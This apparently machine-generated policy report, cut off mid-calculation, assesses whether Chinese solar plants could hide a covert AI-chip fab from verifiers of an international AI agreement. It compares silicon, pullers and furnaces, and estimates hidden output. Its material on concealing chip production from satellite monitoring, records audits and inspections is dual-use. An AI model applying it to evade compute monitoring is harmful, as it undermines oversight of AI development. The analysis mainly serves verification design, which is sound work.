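# Crystalline-silicon solar plants as cover for chip fabrication

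## What a hidden chip fab would need from a solar plant

Most solar cells and nearly all computer chips start as purified silicon. Both industries melt the silicon, grow crystals from the melt, saw the crystals into thin wafers, and use hot furnaces to add traces of boron or phosphorus that change how the wafers conduct electricity. Chips are much harder to make than solar cells, but the early stages look alike and many of the machines share names. Proposed international agreements to limit AI chips would fail if a government could make chips in a secret plant, and such a plant might be hidden in a solar factory. China is the obvious case to examine because it has a very large solar industry and an advanced chip industry that foreign export controls have partly cut off from its suppliers.

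### Solar factories and chip fabs

The solar chain begins at chemical plants, which purify silicon into chunks or granules called polysilicon. Ingot makers melt the polysilicon and slowly draw a single crystal out of the melt on a seed, a method called Czochralski pulling. Wire saws cut the ingot into wafers. A cell line then roughens the surface of each wafer, adds boron or phosphorus, coats the wafer to reduce reflection and prints metal contacts on it. Module makers wire the cells together and seal them under glass. A solar cell is electrically simple, in effect one large diode as wide as the wafer. Making one takes around a dozen main steps, and a small flaw reduces its efficiency only slightly.

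A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, puts circuits on wafers. A logic fab makes processors, including the ones that train and run AI systems. Each wafer goes through the same short cycle many times. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography scanner projects part of the circuit pattern onto that layer. A developer then washes away part of the layer, and an etching machine cuts into the film where it is bare. At some stages an implanter also shoots atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the bare silicon, which is called doping. The wafer is then cleaned and polished, and the next cycle starts. The early cycles form the transistors, and the later ones build the layers of metal wiring that connect them.

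Chip fabrication takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced line. At the end it carries dozens of separate rectangular circuits called dies, each with billions of transistors, and one badly placed speck of dust can ruin a die.

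A solar plant might help a hidden fab more by concealing it than by saving money. According to IAPS, a new fab costs $10–20 billion, and the machines account for 70–80% of that. A ready-made solar building could therefore save at most the remaining 20–30%, and in practice less, because that share also covers a cleanroom and utilities that a solar plant may not have.

### Why hidden production matters to an AI agreement

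Software is easy to copy and hard to count, so many proposals for limiting advanced AI count chips instead. One of the fullest drafts comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to sit in a declared and monitored building. (The H100 is a widely used AI processor, and writers on this subject often measure other chips in "H100-equivalents".)

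Monitors would have to find the chips that already exist and track new ones from the moment of production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out how much the first task depends on the second. If no new chip can escape tracking, monitors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. With a hidden fab, they would have to keep searching for as long as it ran, and the hidden stock would grow every month.

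Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, an international technical body would monitor plants that make or might make AI chips. It would also cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop wherever the body could not track the output. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consensus of an executive council. Scher and colleagues explain that the equipment rule is stricter because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that builds up a chip industry and then leaves the agreement could go on producing for many. The council could also cap yearly output.

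One paragraph of the article provides for a monitored chip plant that closes or switches to other work, but none provides for a factory that converts from another industry to chipmaking, as a solar plant would. The article's general aim of preventing unmonitored supply chains would cover such a conversion, but the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that hasn't been written.

### What the proposals say about undeclared fabs

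An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three ways a state could make secret chips: under-reporting the output of a declared fab, running undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or building an undeclared fab. The idea of a "secret room" belongs to the second case. Inspectors would compare such a fab with its declared floor plan, look for unlisted machines, and watch what passes through the gates. A solar factory would not be on the list of declared fabs, so these checks would not cover it. For undeclared fabs, Baker proposes satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring sales by equipment and material suppliers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site.

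The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason to take undeclared plants seriously. Baker finds that the older safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which concentrated on declared nuclear sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. He counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, and routine inspection of known sites contributed little to any of these discoveries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the lead came mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. Iraq was the exception, because the agency had extraordinary powers there after the Gulf War.

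Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nevertheless judge that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". They would rather track chips from a small number of fabs (fewer than 20 matter for AI, by their count) than hunt for hidden data centers. They think satellites could spot fab construction. They warn that satellite images may not distinguish some data centers from other industrial buildings, but they don'tent this warning to fabs. They also describe their feasibility ratings as quick, low-confidence estimates.

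*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is equally brief on remote sensing of chip plants. Its summary lists semiconductor manufacturing among the things that visual and thermal images could reveal, but its discussion of the method covers only data centers. It covers inspections in more detail. An inspector who finds an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, the most advanced kind, can infer what class of chip the plant can make, and the floor area or number of scanners puts an upper limit on output. The paper's tables of evasion methods include hidden manufacturing capacity and the local manufacture of chips, which would leave no trace in customs data. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds little detail. It lists watching for new fab construction, inspecting fabs, and confirming shutdowns by satellite and electricity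 monitoring.

Koopmanschap and Barten make the strongest claim, that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the fabs required are too complex and too big. They expect this to change as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, but they think a fab would still be easier to find than the small data centers that would matter by then. They do not support these claims with detailed analysis or estimate how small or simple a useful fab could be.

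Much of this confidence rests on how few companies make up the supply chain. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. These facts are weaker evidence against a hidden plant in China, which would not use TSMC and might use older technology. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. The supply-chain argument still applies where China depends on foreign machines, and scanners are the main example. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), attributes all shipments of EUV scanners and 90% of shipments of the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners to the Dutch company ASML.

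None of these proposals mentions solar plants when discussing chip production. Wasil and colleagues come closest, suggesting that a state might place a secret data center inside a power plant to mask its electricity use. The arguments for and against solar plants as cover therefore have to start from the factories themselves.

### Three uses of a solar plant

A hidden fab might use only a solar plant's shell, meaning the building and its utilities without the machines inside. The solar line might have been removed or never have existed. Methods that look for new fab construction work less well here, because the building may have been built years earlier and described accurately at the time.

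Alternatively, the solar line might keep running as cover. Its normal business would then explain the trucks, staff, gas deliveries and electricity bill. This conflicts with using the building as a shell, because the more space the fab takes over, the less solar production remains to explain the site's activity.

The fab might also get silicon from the solar industry, so that it would not have to buy wafers or raw material from suppliers that a verifier watches. But even if solar silicon were good enough for chips, that would not make a solar factory a good hiding place, because silicon is easy to truck and the fab would not need to be nearby.

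### Who would be looking

How well a solar plant would hide a chip fab depends on who is looking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes unilateral verification, which a state can do without the other side's help, from cooperative verification, which needs the other side's participation. Satellite imaging is a unilateral method that can show roofs, cooling equipment, power lines, construction and traffic, and infrared sensors can also detect heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images among the less robust supplements to other methods, although that assessment is about data centers.

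Utility and company records include power bills, customs data, equipment orders, permits and accounts. Some are public, some would be available through an agreement, and some could be obtained only through espionage. These records are useful because a cover story has to match all of them at once. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that certain material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. A solar company that bought machines with no use in solar production would create a similar mismatch between its records and its cover story.

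Records can also mislead by following legal boundaries instead of physical ones. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that are joined by a bridge. An overhead track carries wafers across it, so the two operate as one fab. United States export rules treated them as separate and restricted only one. Both were known chip plants, but the case shows that a verifier has to trace where wafers go instead of relying on the property register.

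Cover is least useful against an inspector inside the building, who can open doors and look at machines, so its main purpose would be to prevent a visit. Its value therefore depends heavily on how much suspicion a visit requires. Under the IAEA's older agreements, the agency could in principle demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but Baker reports that in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first and rarely made such visits. Under the later Additional Protocols, the political bar is much lower. A solar plant that could pass as innocent under the older rules might not escape a visit under the newer ones.

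### The reference hidden fab

Whether a solar plant could hide a fab depends on the fab's size. The example used throughout, the reference hidden fab, starts 5,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across. It makes chips of the 7-nanometer class (the name of a generation, not the size of any one part) using DUV scanners and no EUV. SMIC has shown that this is possible. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI processors on its roughly 7- and 6-nanometer processes. Leaving out EUV is also fairer to the hider, who could hardly expect to buy EUV scanners unnoticed from their only maker.

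A rough estimate of yearly output needs a die size and a yield, the share of dies that work. Both are assumptions here. Suppose that each die has an area of 800 mm², which is large even for an AI processor. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With d = 300 mm and S = 800 mm² the result is 88 − 24, or about 65 after rounding at the end. At 60,000 wafers a year, the fab would produce 3.9 million dies, good and bad.

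We can convert dies into computing power by assuming that each finished AI chip contains two dies and performs like Huawei's Ascend 910C, which also has two. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put the 910C's performance at 60% of an H100's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

| Assumed yield | Working dies per year | Two-die AI chips per year | H100-equivalents per year |
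|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 780,000 | 390,000 | about 230,000 |
| 50% | 1,950,000 | 975,000 | about 590,000 |
| 80% | 3,120,000 | 1,560,000 | about 940,000 |

At 50% yield, the fab would make about 1,600 H100-equivalents a day, a hundred times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft begins to require monitoring. At 20% yield, its daily output would still be forty times that threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's existing AI chips have no traceable owner, and at 50% yield the fab would add about as many each year. A much smaller fab would also matter to an agreement, but a fab's size does not fall in proportion to its output, because it needs at least one of nearly every machine no matter how few wafers it runs.

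These are upper limits because they assume that the plant runs at full capacity all year, with no months lost to starting up. More importantly, turning a logic die into an AI chip requires high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and a solar plant helps with neither. The hider would need a stockpile, a diverted supply or further secret plants, and would then have to put the finished chips in data centers that monitors might find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than a week's output at 50% yield.

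### The argument for credible cover

The argument that a solar plant could hide such a fab has five premises:

1. The silicon and the furnaces are alike, so a solar company already has, or can buy without comment, much of what a fab needs.
2. The hider could add what a solar plant lacks, chiefly fine lithography and very clean air.
3. A solar plant uses so much electricity that the fab's consumption would disappear into it.
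4. The buildings would serve, both in what they can physically hold and in how they look from above.
5. The solar sector is too large for anyone to check.

The most important premises are that the hider can obtain scanners and keep the air clean enough, because without both there is no fab to hide. Similarities between the two industries' silicon and furnaces would help the hider but are not essential, because a state could obtain chip wafers in other ways. Electricity use matters mostly to someone reading utility records, and the building's exterior mostly to someone studying satellite images. Neither would fool an inspector standing next to a scanner, so a hider who has met every other condition still depends on the size of the solar sector to keep inspectors away.

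## Ingots and wafers: solar silicon and chip silicon

The case for using a solar plant as cover starts with silicon, because a solar company already buys it, melts it and grows crystals from it. Solar silicon production closely resembles chip silicon production at first, but the resemblance weakens at every later step.

### Polysilicon

Both industries buy polysilicon. Most of it comes from the Siemens process, in which a gas containing silicon deposits solid silicon on hot rods. Workers then break the rods into chunks. Fluidized-bed reactors make the rest as small granules. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, or ITRPV (2026), puts granules at about 15% of the market in 2025. Makers of chip wafers prefer chunks, partly because granules have more surface that can pick up dirt.

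Solar-grade and electronic-grade silicon used to differ widely in purity. Around 2007, Gale's *Examining solar panel manufacturing requirements* reported metal levels of up to 1,000 parts per billion (ppb) in solar-grade silicon and less than 30 ppb in electronic-grade silicon. Solar companies had long bought material that the chip industry had rejected.

The gap has since narrowed, because newer solar cells need purer silicon. Under China's voluntary guidelines for solar manufacturers, new polysilicon projects should meet either the third class of the national electronic-grade standard or the top class of the standard for granules. This condition appears in both the current edition, *光伏制造行业规范条件（2024年本）* (2024), and the previous one, *光伏制造行业规范条件（2021年本）* (2021). Existing plants may still sell ordinary solar grade. The third class is the lowest on the electronic-grade scale, and makers of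 wafers for advanced logic typically ask for silicon that is 99.999999999% pure ("eleven nines"), while good solar polysilicon has around nine nines.

### Pulling the crystal

At the ingot plant, workers load polysilicon into a quartz crucible inside a sealed furnace, called a puller, and melt it at a little over 1,400 °C. In Czochralski pulling, the puller raises a rotating seed crystal from the melt, and silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its crystal pattern. Chip ingots grow the same way, and in both industries the whole ingot has to be a single crystal.

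A solar plant gets as much as it can from each crucible by adding more silicon while it is still hot and pulling another ingot. *中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025年）*, the roadmap of China's solar industry association (刘, 江 and colleagues, 2025), puts the total charge at about 3,700 kg per crucible in 2024, up from 3,300 kg the year before. A maker of 300 mm chip wafers typically loads a few hundred kilograms, pulls one crystal and throws the crucible away.

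The difference matters because of segregation. As silicon freezes, it leaves most metal atoms behind in the liquid, so pulling a crystal also purifies it. The standard formula is

C_s = k C₀ (1 − f)^(k − 1)

where C₀ is the impurity's concentration in the melt at the start, f is the fraction of the melt that has frozen, and C_s is the concentration in the crystal forming at that moment. The segregation coefficient k is the ratio between the concentrations in the new solid and in the liquid beside it. The formula assumes a well-stirred melt and no fresh contamination.

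For iron, k is about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose that the melt starts with 1,000 ppb of iron, as bad as the worst solar silicon of 2007. When 80% of it has frozen, the new crystal contains

8 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 ppb × 0.2⁻¹ ≈ 0.04 ppb

which is about 2 × 10¹² iron atoms per cubic centimeter. Chip wafers usually have to stay below about 10¹⁰, so this crystal would fail. But the result is proportional to C₀. A melt with 1 ppb of iron, which good modern polysilicon can achieve, gives 2 × 10⁹ and passes. Iron in the raw material is therefore no longer a reason to rule out solar polysilicon.

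Recharging works against this purification because nearly all the iron stays in the crucible. If each ingot takes 80% of the melt and the operator refills the crucible to the same level each time, the eighth ingot starts from a melt with 6.6 times as much iron as the first. Segregation also removes little of the doping elements boron (k ≈ 0.8) and phosphorus (k ≈ 0.35). The polysilicon maker has to remove those earlier, which is one reason electronic grade costs more.

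Oxygen enters the melt from the quartz crucible. Under the 2024 guidelines, most n-type solar wafers (those containing phosphorus) should contain less than 12 oxygen atoms per million; the 2021 edition allowed 14. Chip wafers often contain about the same amount. Solar companies mostly want less oxygen, but chip customers order a narrow range because oxygen forms specks that trap stray metals deep in the wafer but damage transistors near the surface.

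Growers of 300 mm chip crystals control oxygen by putting a strong magnet around the puller to slow the currents in the molten silicon. An inspector could see the magnet, but it would be weak evidence of chip production because some recent solar pullers can also carry one.

Chip growers also control defects that are only a few atoms across when they form. The type of defect depends on the ratio V/G, where V is the pulling speed and G is the temperature gradient in the crystal just above the melt. When the ratio is too high, the gaps left by missing atoms gather into voids around 100 nanometers wide, and when it is too low, surplus atoms form small faults. Such a void is wider than the spacing between transistors in a 7-nanometer chip, but it hardly affects a single large device such as a solar cell. Solar plants therefore pull fast, while chip growers either pull slowly within a narrow range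 or bury the voids under a fresh layer of silicon.

### The 210 mm wafer

The two kinds of ingot look most alike when the solar plant makes 210 mm wafers, a format that the Chinese company TCL Zhonghuan introduced in the second half of 2019, according to a 2023 filing by its auditor, PwC. A square wafer with 210 mm sides measures 210 × √2 ≈ 297 mm from corner to corner, so the plant has to grow a round crystal almost 300 mm across, the diameter of an advanced chip wafer. The format's trade name, G12, refers to 12 inches. A visitor walking past the pullers could easily mistake these crystals for chip ingots, or chip ingots for solar ones.

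The 210 mm format is common enough that a plant could plausibly cite it to explain large pullers. 刘 and colleagues report that 210 mm squares made up 19% of Chinese wafer shipments in 2024, and that rectangular wafers, many with one 210 mm side, made up a further 27%. The equipment can also make smaller sizes, as 普华永道 notes, so one cannot tell what a plant is growing from the size of its pullers.

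Solar and chip production differ from the first cut onward. A solar plant crops the ends of the ingot and saws off its four rounded sides, which leaves about 62% of the cross-section. The offcuts are remelted. The remaining block is too small for 300 mm wafers, because the largest circle that fits in it is 210 mm across. A chip-wafer maker instead grinds the ingot into an exact cylinder and cuts a small notch along it to mark the crystal's orientation. Grinding removes some silicon, so the crystal must start slightly wider than 300 mm, and one grown for 210 mm squares may be too narrow. The same puller could probably grow a wider one. An inspector who saw round ingots bypass the squaring saw would have good reason to ask where they were going.

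### Sawing and finishing

Solar wafer makers try to get as many wafers as possible from each kilogram of silicon. They push the block through a web of fine wire coated with diamond grit. 刘 and colleagues report that in 2024 the wire's core measured 33 to 35 micrometers and wafers for TOPCon cells, now the most common type, averaged 130 micrometers thick. They count about 52 of these wafers, in the 210 mm size, per kilogram of block. At that rate each wafer uses 187 micrometers of the block's length, so the saw turns roughly 30% of the silicon into dust or broken pieces. Workers then unglue and wash the wafers, and machines sort them by thickness, resistance and visible damage, after which they are ready for sale.

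Sawing is an early step in making a chip wafer. The slices are much thicker than solar wafers, and the maker rounds their edges to prevent chipping, grinds both faces flat, etches away the grinding damage, and polishes the faces to a mirror finish with a fine silica slurry. A finished 300 mm wafer is 775 micrometers thick. Its surface is level to within tens of nanometers across an area the size of a die, because a scanner cannot focus on an uneven surface. Solar buyers accept thickness differences of around 25 micrometers, about a thousand times as much, and cell makers roughen the surface so that it reflects less light.

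Wafers for logic chips usually get one more step, epitaxy. A reactor heats the wafer to more than 1,000 °C and grows a few micrometers of very pure silicon on it. This layer continues the crystal beneath and covers the crystal's voids. NSIG, a Shanghai company that makes chip wafers, sells its 300 mm epitaxial wafers mainly for logic chips and power devices, according to its answers to the Shanghai Stock Exchange in 立信会计师事务所's *关于上海硅产业集团股份有限公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复* (2026).

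| | 210 mm solar wafer (TOPCon) | 300 mm wafer for logic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Square | Disc with a notch |
| Thickness | About 130 micrometers | 775 micrometers |
| Weight | 13 g | 128 g |
| Usual added element | Phosphorus | Boron |
| Oxygen | Below 12 atoms per million | A narrow range, often between 10 and 15 |
| Variation | About 25 micrometers in thickness | Tens of nanometers in flatness, per die-sized area |
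| Surface | As sawn | Mirror polish, usually with an epitaxial layer |
| Price | Well under $1 | About $100 |

The prices are estimates. 立信会计师事务所 gives world sales of chip wafers in 2025 as $12.7 billion and shipments as 12.9 billion square inches. That is about $1 per square inch, or about $110 for a 300 mm wafer, which has an area of 110 square inches. ITRPV puts the average price of a finished solar module at $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025. A 210 mm solar wafer becomes a cell of about 11 watts, so even as part of a finished module it sells for only about $1.

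The extra steps leave traces in a factory's waste and purchase records. *光伏硅片制造业绿色工厂评价要求* (邓, 张 and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese standard for rating green solar wafer factories, lists the normal solid waste as used quartz and graphite, silicon sludge, worn diamond wire, sediment from water treatment, and ordinary refuse. Spent polishing slurry would be out of place, as would orders for polishing machines or epitaxial reactors. An auditor with access to these records could notice either one without entering the building.

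### One company that makes both

TCL Zhonghuan is a good test of how easily a solar plant could switch to chip silicon, because the group makes both kinds of wafer. In mid-2023 it could grow crystals for 165 gigawatts (GW) of solar cells a year and slice wafers for 146 GW, according to PwC. BDO China Shu Lun Pan, an accounting firm, names it among China's leading makers of 200 mm chip wafers. A separate subsidiary, Zhonghuan Leading, makes the group's 200 mm and 300 mm chip wafers with its own crystal pullers and its own polishing and epitaxy lines, though both businesses have plants in Yixing and Hohhot.

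TCL Zhonghuan advertises knowledge as what its chip and solar businesses share. In the filing by 普华永道, the company argues that its semiconductor experience will help it make TOPCon cells, because some of the steps resemble those used for chips. Silicon can also move from the chip industry to the solar industry, as it did when solar companies bought chip makers' rejects. Moving it the other way is much harder, because solar blocks have the wrong shape and solar wafers are too thin to polish into chip wafers.

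A 300 mm chip wafer sells for at least a hundred times as much as a solar wafer, so the group would profit greatly if it could make chip wafers on its solar lines. It keeps separate lines for the two, which is fair evidence that it cannot. This is weaker evidence of what a state could do by setting aside a few pullers in a large solar plant and upgrading them. A group like this one employs people who know how to grow both kinds of crystal, and such a small operation would not need to make a profit.

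### How much silicon a solar plant could mask

The reference hidden fab starts 5,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has a volume of π × (15 cm)² × 0.0775 cm ≈ 55 cm³. Silicon weighs 2.33 grams per cubic centimeter, so a wafer weighs about 128 grams and a month's supply weighs 0.64 tonnes. Cropping, sawing and grinding waste some silicon, and a fab also uses test wafers to check its machines, so a generous allowance is triple that figure, or about 2 tonnes a month.

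A solar ingot plant that supplies 20 GW of cells a year, or 1.67 GW a month, uses by contrast about 3,000 tonnes of polysilicon a month. By the figures of 刘 and colleagues, a kilogram of squared ingot yields 52 wafers of about 11.2 watts each, or 582 watts in total, which works out to 1.72 grams of ingot per watt. Growing each kilogram of squared ingot takes 1.06 kg of polysilicon, so each watt requires 1.82 grams of polysilicon. In 2007 it required 7 grams, according to Gale.

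The hidden fab's 2 tonnes would be less than 0.1% of that. The solar plant ordinarily loses about 170 tonnes a month before sawing, and a verifier who could account for 99% of its silicon would still be missing 30 tonnes. Comparing ingots with wafers would not help much either, because a gap between the two can have an innocent explanation. In 2023, for example, TCL Zhonghuan had the capacity to grow 19 GW more crystal than it could slice.

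The pullers would be almost as easy to overlook. At slightly more than a millimeter of crystal per wafer, 5,000 wafers require five or six meters of good ingot, or about four crystals a month. One or two pullers could grow that in a hall that holds hundreds. Pulling uses more electricity than any other step in a solar ingot plant, but one or two extra machines would not noticeably change the plant's total use.

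A solar plant could therefore mask the fab's raw silicon almost completely. This helps the hider very little, because polysilicon is easy to get without a solar plant. *光伏制造业2026年展望* (王, 2026) cites world production of 1.96 million tonnes in 2024, more than 92% of it in China. 广州期货交易所 (2024), the Guangzhou Futures Exchange, sets its polysilicon contract at 3 tonnes, so the smallest trade would supply the hidden fab for about six weeks.

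Finished chip wafers are harder to get, so a verifier would do better to watch those. According to *突围“硅屏障”* (唐, 2025), five companies hold about 80% of the world's capacity for 300 mm wafers, and Japanese firms dominate the market. New customers usually need one to two years to test and approve a supplier's wafers. NSIG describes itself as the only Chinese supplier of wafers for advanced processes at many of the country's main fabs, and says that China remains short of high-end 300 mm wafers. The company has an interest in overstating its position, but if its account is roughly right, inspectors at a few factories could track most of the suitable wafers made in China.

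Even so, the amounts are small enough to divert. NSIG alone could make 850,000 wafers of 300 mm a month in 2025, and the hidden fab would take 0.6% of that. The trade association SEMI, quoted by 立信会计师事务所, forecasts that all the 300 mm fabs in China will be able to process 3.21 million wafers a month in 2026. A known fab could order slightly more than it needs and pass the extra wafers to the hidden one. A state could also buy wafers before an agreement took effect. A year's supply would cost $6 million, at about $100 a wafer, and fit in a few shipping containers.

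If verifiers tracked every chip wafer closely, a hider might have to grow crystals in secret, which would make solar pullers more valuable to them. The solar business would explain the polysilicon and the pullers, but not the polishing and epitaxy machines, which the hider would have to buy and install somewhere.

The shared equipment would also save little money. At the prices 刘 and colleagues report for 2024, all the pulling and slicing machines for a 20 GW solar plant cost about 2 billion yuan, or $280 million. That is less than 3% of $10 billion, the low end of IAPS's cost range for a new logic fab. A state that already had scanners and the other expensive machines a fab needs would be unlikely to fail for lack of silicon.

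## Cell lines: furnaces and coating tools that share names with chip tools

Solar machinery might be more useful than solar silicon to someone hiding a chip fab. A plant that turns solar wafers into cells uses diffusion furnaces, chemical baths and several kinds of coating machine, and a logic fab uses machines with the same names. An invoice may show only the name, but an inspector can also see how a machine holds its wafers, how many it takes at once and which gases feed it, and the two industries differ a great deal on these points.

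Chinese factories publish environmental impact reports that describe their equipment in detail. One covers a TOPCon plant that Han's Laser (大族激光) planned in 2024 for Zhangjiagang. Its eight lines and 800 staff would make 3.8 GW of cells a year from 495 million wafers, each 182 mm square. The plant would occupy a building already under construction, and the company put the cost at 1.06 billion yuan, or about $150 million.

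### From wafer to cell

The wafers arrive with damage from the wire saw. Baths of hot sodium hydroxide dissolve the damaged layer and then etch the surface into pyramids 1 to 5 micrometers high, which help the cell trap light. This step, called texturing, handles 720 wafers per batch.

The wafers then enter a diffusion furnace, a quartz tube at 800 to 1,050 °C. Boron trichloride gas reacts with oxygen and leaves a boron-rich glass on the silicon. Boron atoms move from the glass into the wafer. The wafer already contains phosphorus, so the boron creates a p–n junction, a boundary whose electric field separates the charges that sunlight releases. A laser drives extra boron into narrow strips where metal will later touch the front. A second furnace pushes the rest of the boron deeper and repairs the laser damage.

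Some boron also reaches the edges and the rear, where it would short-circuit the cell. Hydrofluoric acid strips the glass from the rear while a film of water protects the front. Sodium hydroxide then dissolves the exposed silicon and leaves the rear smooth.

The next furnace builds the "tunnel oxide passivated contact" that gives TOPCon its name. It uses low-pressure chemical vapor deposition (LPCVD), in which a gas reacts on hot wafers in a partial vacuum and leaves a solid film. At 560 to 600 °C, oxygen grows a very thin oxide on the rear of the wafer. Silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, then breaks down and covers the oxide with silicon. Electrons can tunnel through the oxide to reach the contact, while the two layers keep the metal from touching the wafer, which would cause many of the charges to be lost.

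A phosphorus furnace at up to 910 °C dopes the new film, and the heat anneals it into a mass of small crystals. Engineers call this film polysilicon, the same name they use for the chunks that go into an ingot furnace. More baths remove silicon that has spread around to the front.

Next, atomic layer deposition (ALD) coats the front with aluminum oxide, which reduces the loss of charges at the surface. Plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition (PECVD) then adds silicon nitride to both sides, mainly to reduce reflection on the front. In PECVD, an electrical discharge breaks up the gases so they can react at only 450 °C.

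Printers press silver paste through a mesh to form the contacts, and a firing furnace bonds the silver to the silicon. Light and heat treatment then repairs some defects, and machines test each cell and sort it by efficiency. 大族激光 expected to reject 1.34% of its cells.

### Machines and materials

The plan lists 109 machines and printing lines for these steps, besides equipment for rework and for cleaning furnace parts.

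| Step | Planned equipment |
|---|---|
| Texturing | 5 bath lines |
| Boron doping | 8 diffusion furnaces, 9 lasers, 12 oxidation furnaces |
| Rear etching | 5 glass-removal machines, 5 bath lines |
| Tunnel oxide and silicon film | 8 LPCVD furnaces |
| Phosphorus doping and anneal | 13 diffusion furnaces |
| Cleaning the front | 5 glass-removal machines, 5 bath lines |
| Aluminum oxide | 4 ALD machines |
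| Silicon nitride | 22 PECVD machines |
| Contacts and sorting | 8 printing lines |

The plant would use about 9,100 tonnes of hydrogen peroxide solution a year, 4,500 tonnes of sodium hydroxide solution, 3,200 tonnes of hydrofluoric acid and 1,500 tonnes of hydrochloric acid. The coating machines and LPCVD furnaces would need 252 tonnes of ammonia, 140 tonnes of nitrous oxide and 124 tonnes of silane. About 3 tonnes each of boron trichloride, phosphorus oxychloride and trimethylaluminum would be enough for all 495 million wafers.

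A logic fab buys many of the same chemicals, so a verifier would learn little from a delivery of silane or hydrofluoric acid. But 大族激光's list contains no light-sensitive film for lithography, no fluorocarbon gases for plasma etching, no polishing slurry and no copper plating solution. A hidden fab would need all of these, and an auditor could look for them in the plant's purchases.

### Heterojunction and back-contact lines

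Heterojunction cell lines need no diffusion furnaces. They coat the wafer with amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure, and then with a transparent conductor. *Solution-processed ZnO as the efficient passivation and electron selective layer* (2018) describes the usual front side: about 6 nm of undoped and 10 nm of doped amorphous silicon, deposited by PECVD at around 200 °C, under 80 nm of indium tin oxide. A sputtering machine applies the oxide by knocking atoms off a solid target. Logic fabs sputter thin metal films, so a heterojunction plant shares the name "sputtering machine" with a fab, but not "diffusion furnace".

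Back-contact cells have all their metal on the rear, where it casts no shadow. 平煤隆基 (2025), a solar company in Henan province that uses technology from the large manufacturer Longi, published a plan to convert an older cell workshop to this design. The new process deposits two silicon films, dopes the first with boron and the second with phosphorus, and uses lasers to divide the rear into separate regions. The plan includes 26 new LPCVD furnaces and 44 new laser machines. Some coating machines suit several designs. TaiyangNews' *Leadmicro Showcases Edge Passivation & PECVD Equipment* describes a PECVD system for heterojunction cells, back-contact cells and tandem cells, which stack two kinds of cell.

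The conversion also shows that a solar plant can have an innocent reason to take in machinery even when it isn't growing. 平煤隆基 planned to keep its phosphorus furnaces, its PECVD machines and four ALD machines, and to buy most of the other process equipment new. Capacity would rise only from 4.70 to 4.72 GW, in the same building and with no additional staff. Truckloads of process machines arriving at such a plant are therefore weak evidence of anything hidden, and a verifier would need to know which machines were delivered.

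### Why a solar furnace cannot dope an advanced transistor

Solar diffusion furnaces are long horizontal tubes. 平煤隆基 loads about 2,200 wafers for each boron run, in back-to-back pairs. Logic fabs use vertical furnaces that hold roughly 100 wafers in a stack, and they do many heating steps in chambers that take one wafer at a time. Chip makers used horizontal tubes for decades before switching to vertical ones, so a solar furnace looks much like equipment from an old fab.

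The most important difference is how far the dopant atoms travel. In a furnace they spread over a distance of about √(Dt), where t is the time and D measures how quickly the atoms move at a given temperature. For boron in silicon at 1,000 °C, D is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per second. After an hour,

√(Dt) = √(1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 3,600) cm ≈ 73 nm

The junction is even deeper, where the boron concentration has fallen to that of the phosphorus already in the wafer. If the boron at the surface is 10,000 times as concentrated as the phosphorus, the junction forms at about 5.5 times √(Dt), or 0.4 micrometers, which works well in a solar cell.

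In a 7-nanometer-class transistor, current flows through an upright fin of silicon only about 7 nm wide and 50 nm tall. Suppose that boron may spread no more than 2 nm from where the designer wants it. The time allowed at 1,000 °C is then

t = (2 × 10⁻⁷ cm)² ÷ (1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per second) ≈ 2.7 seconds

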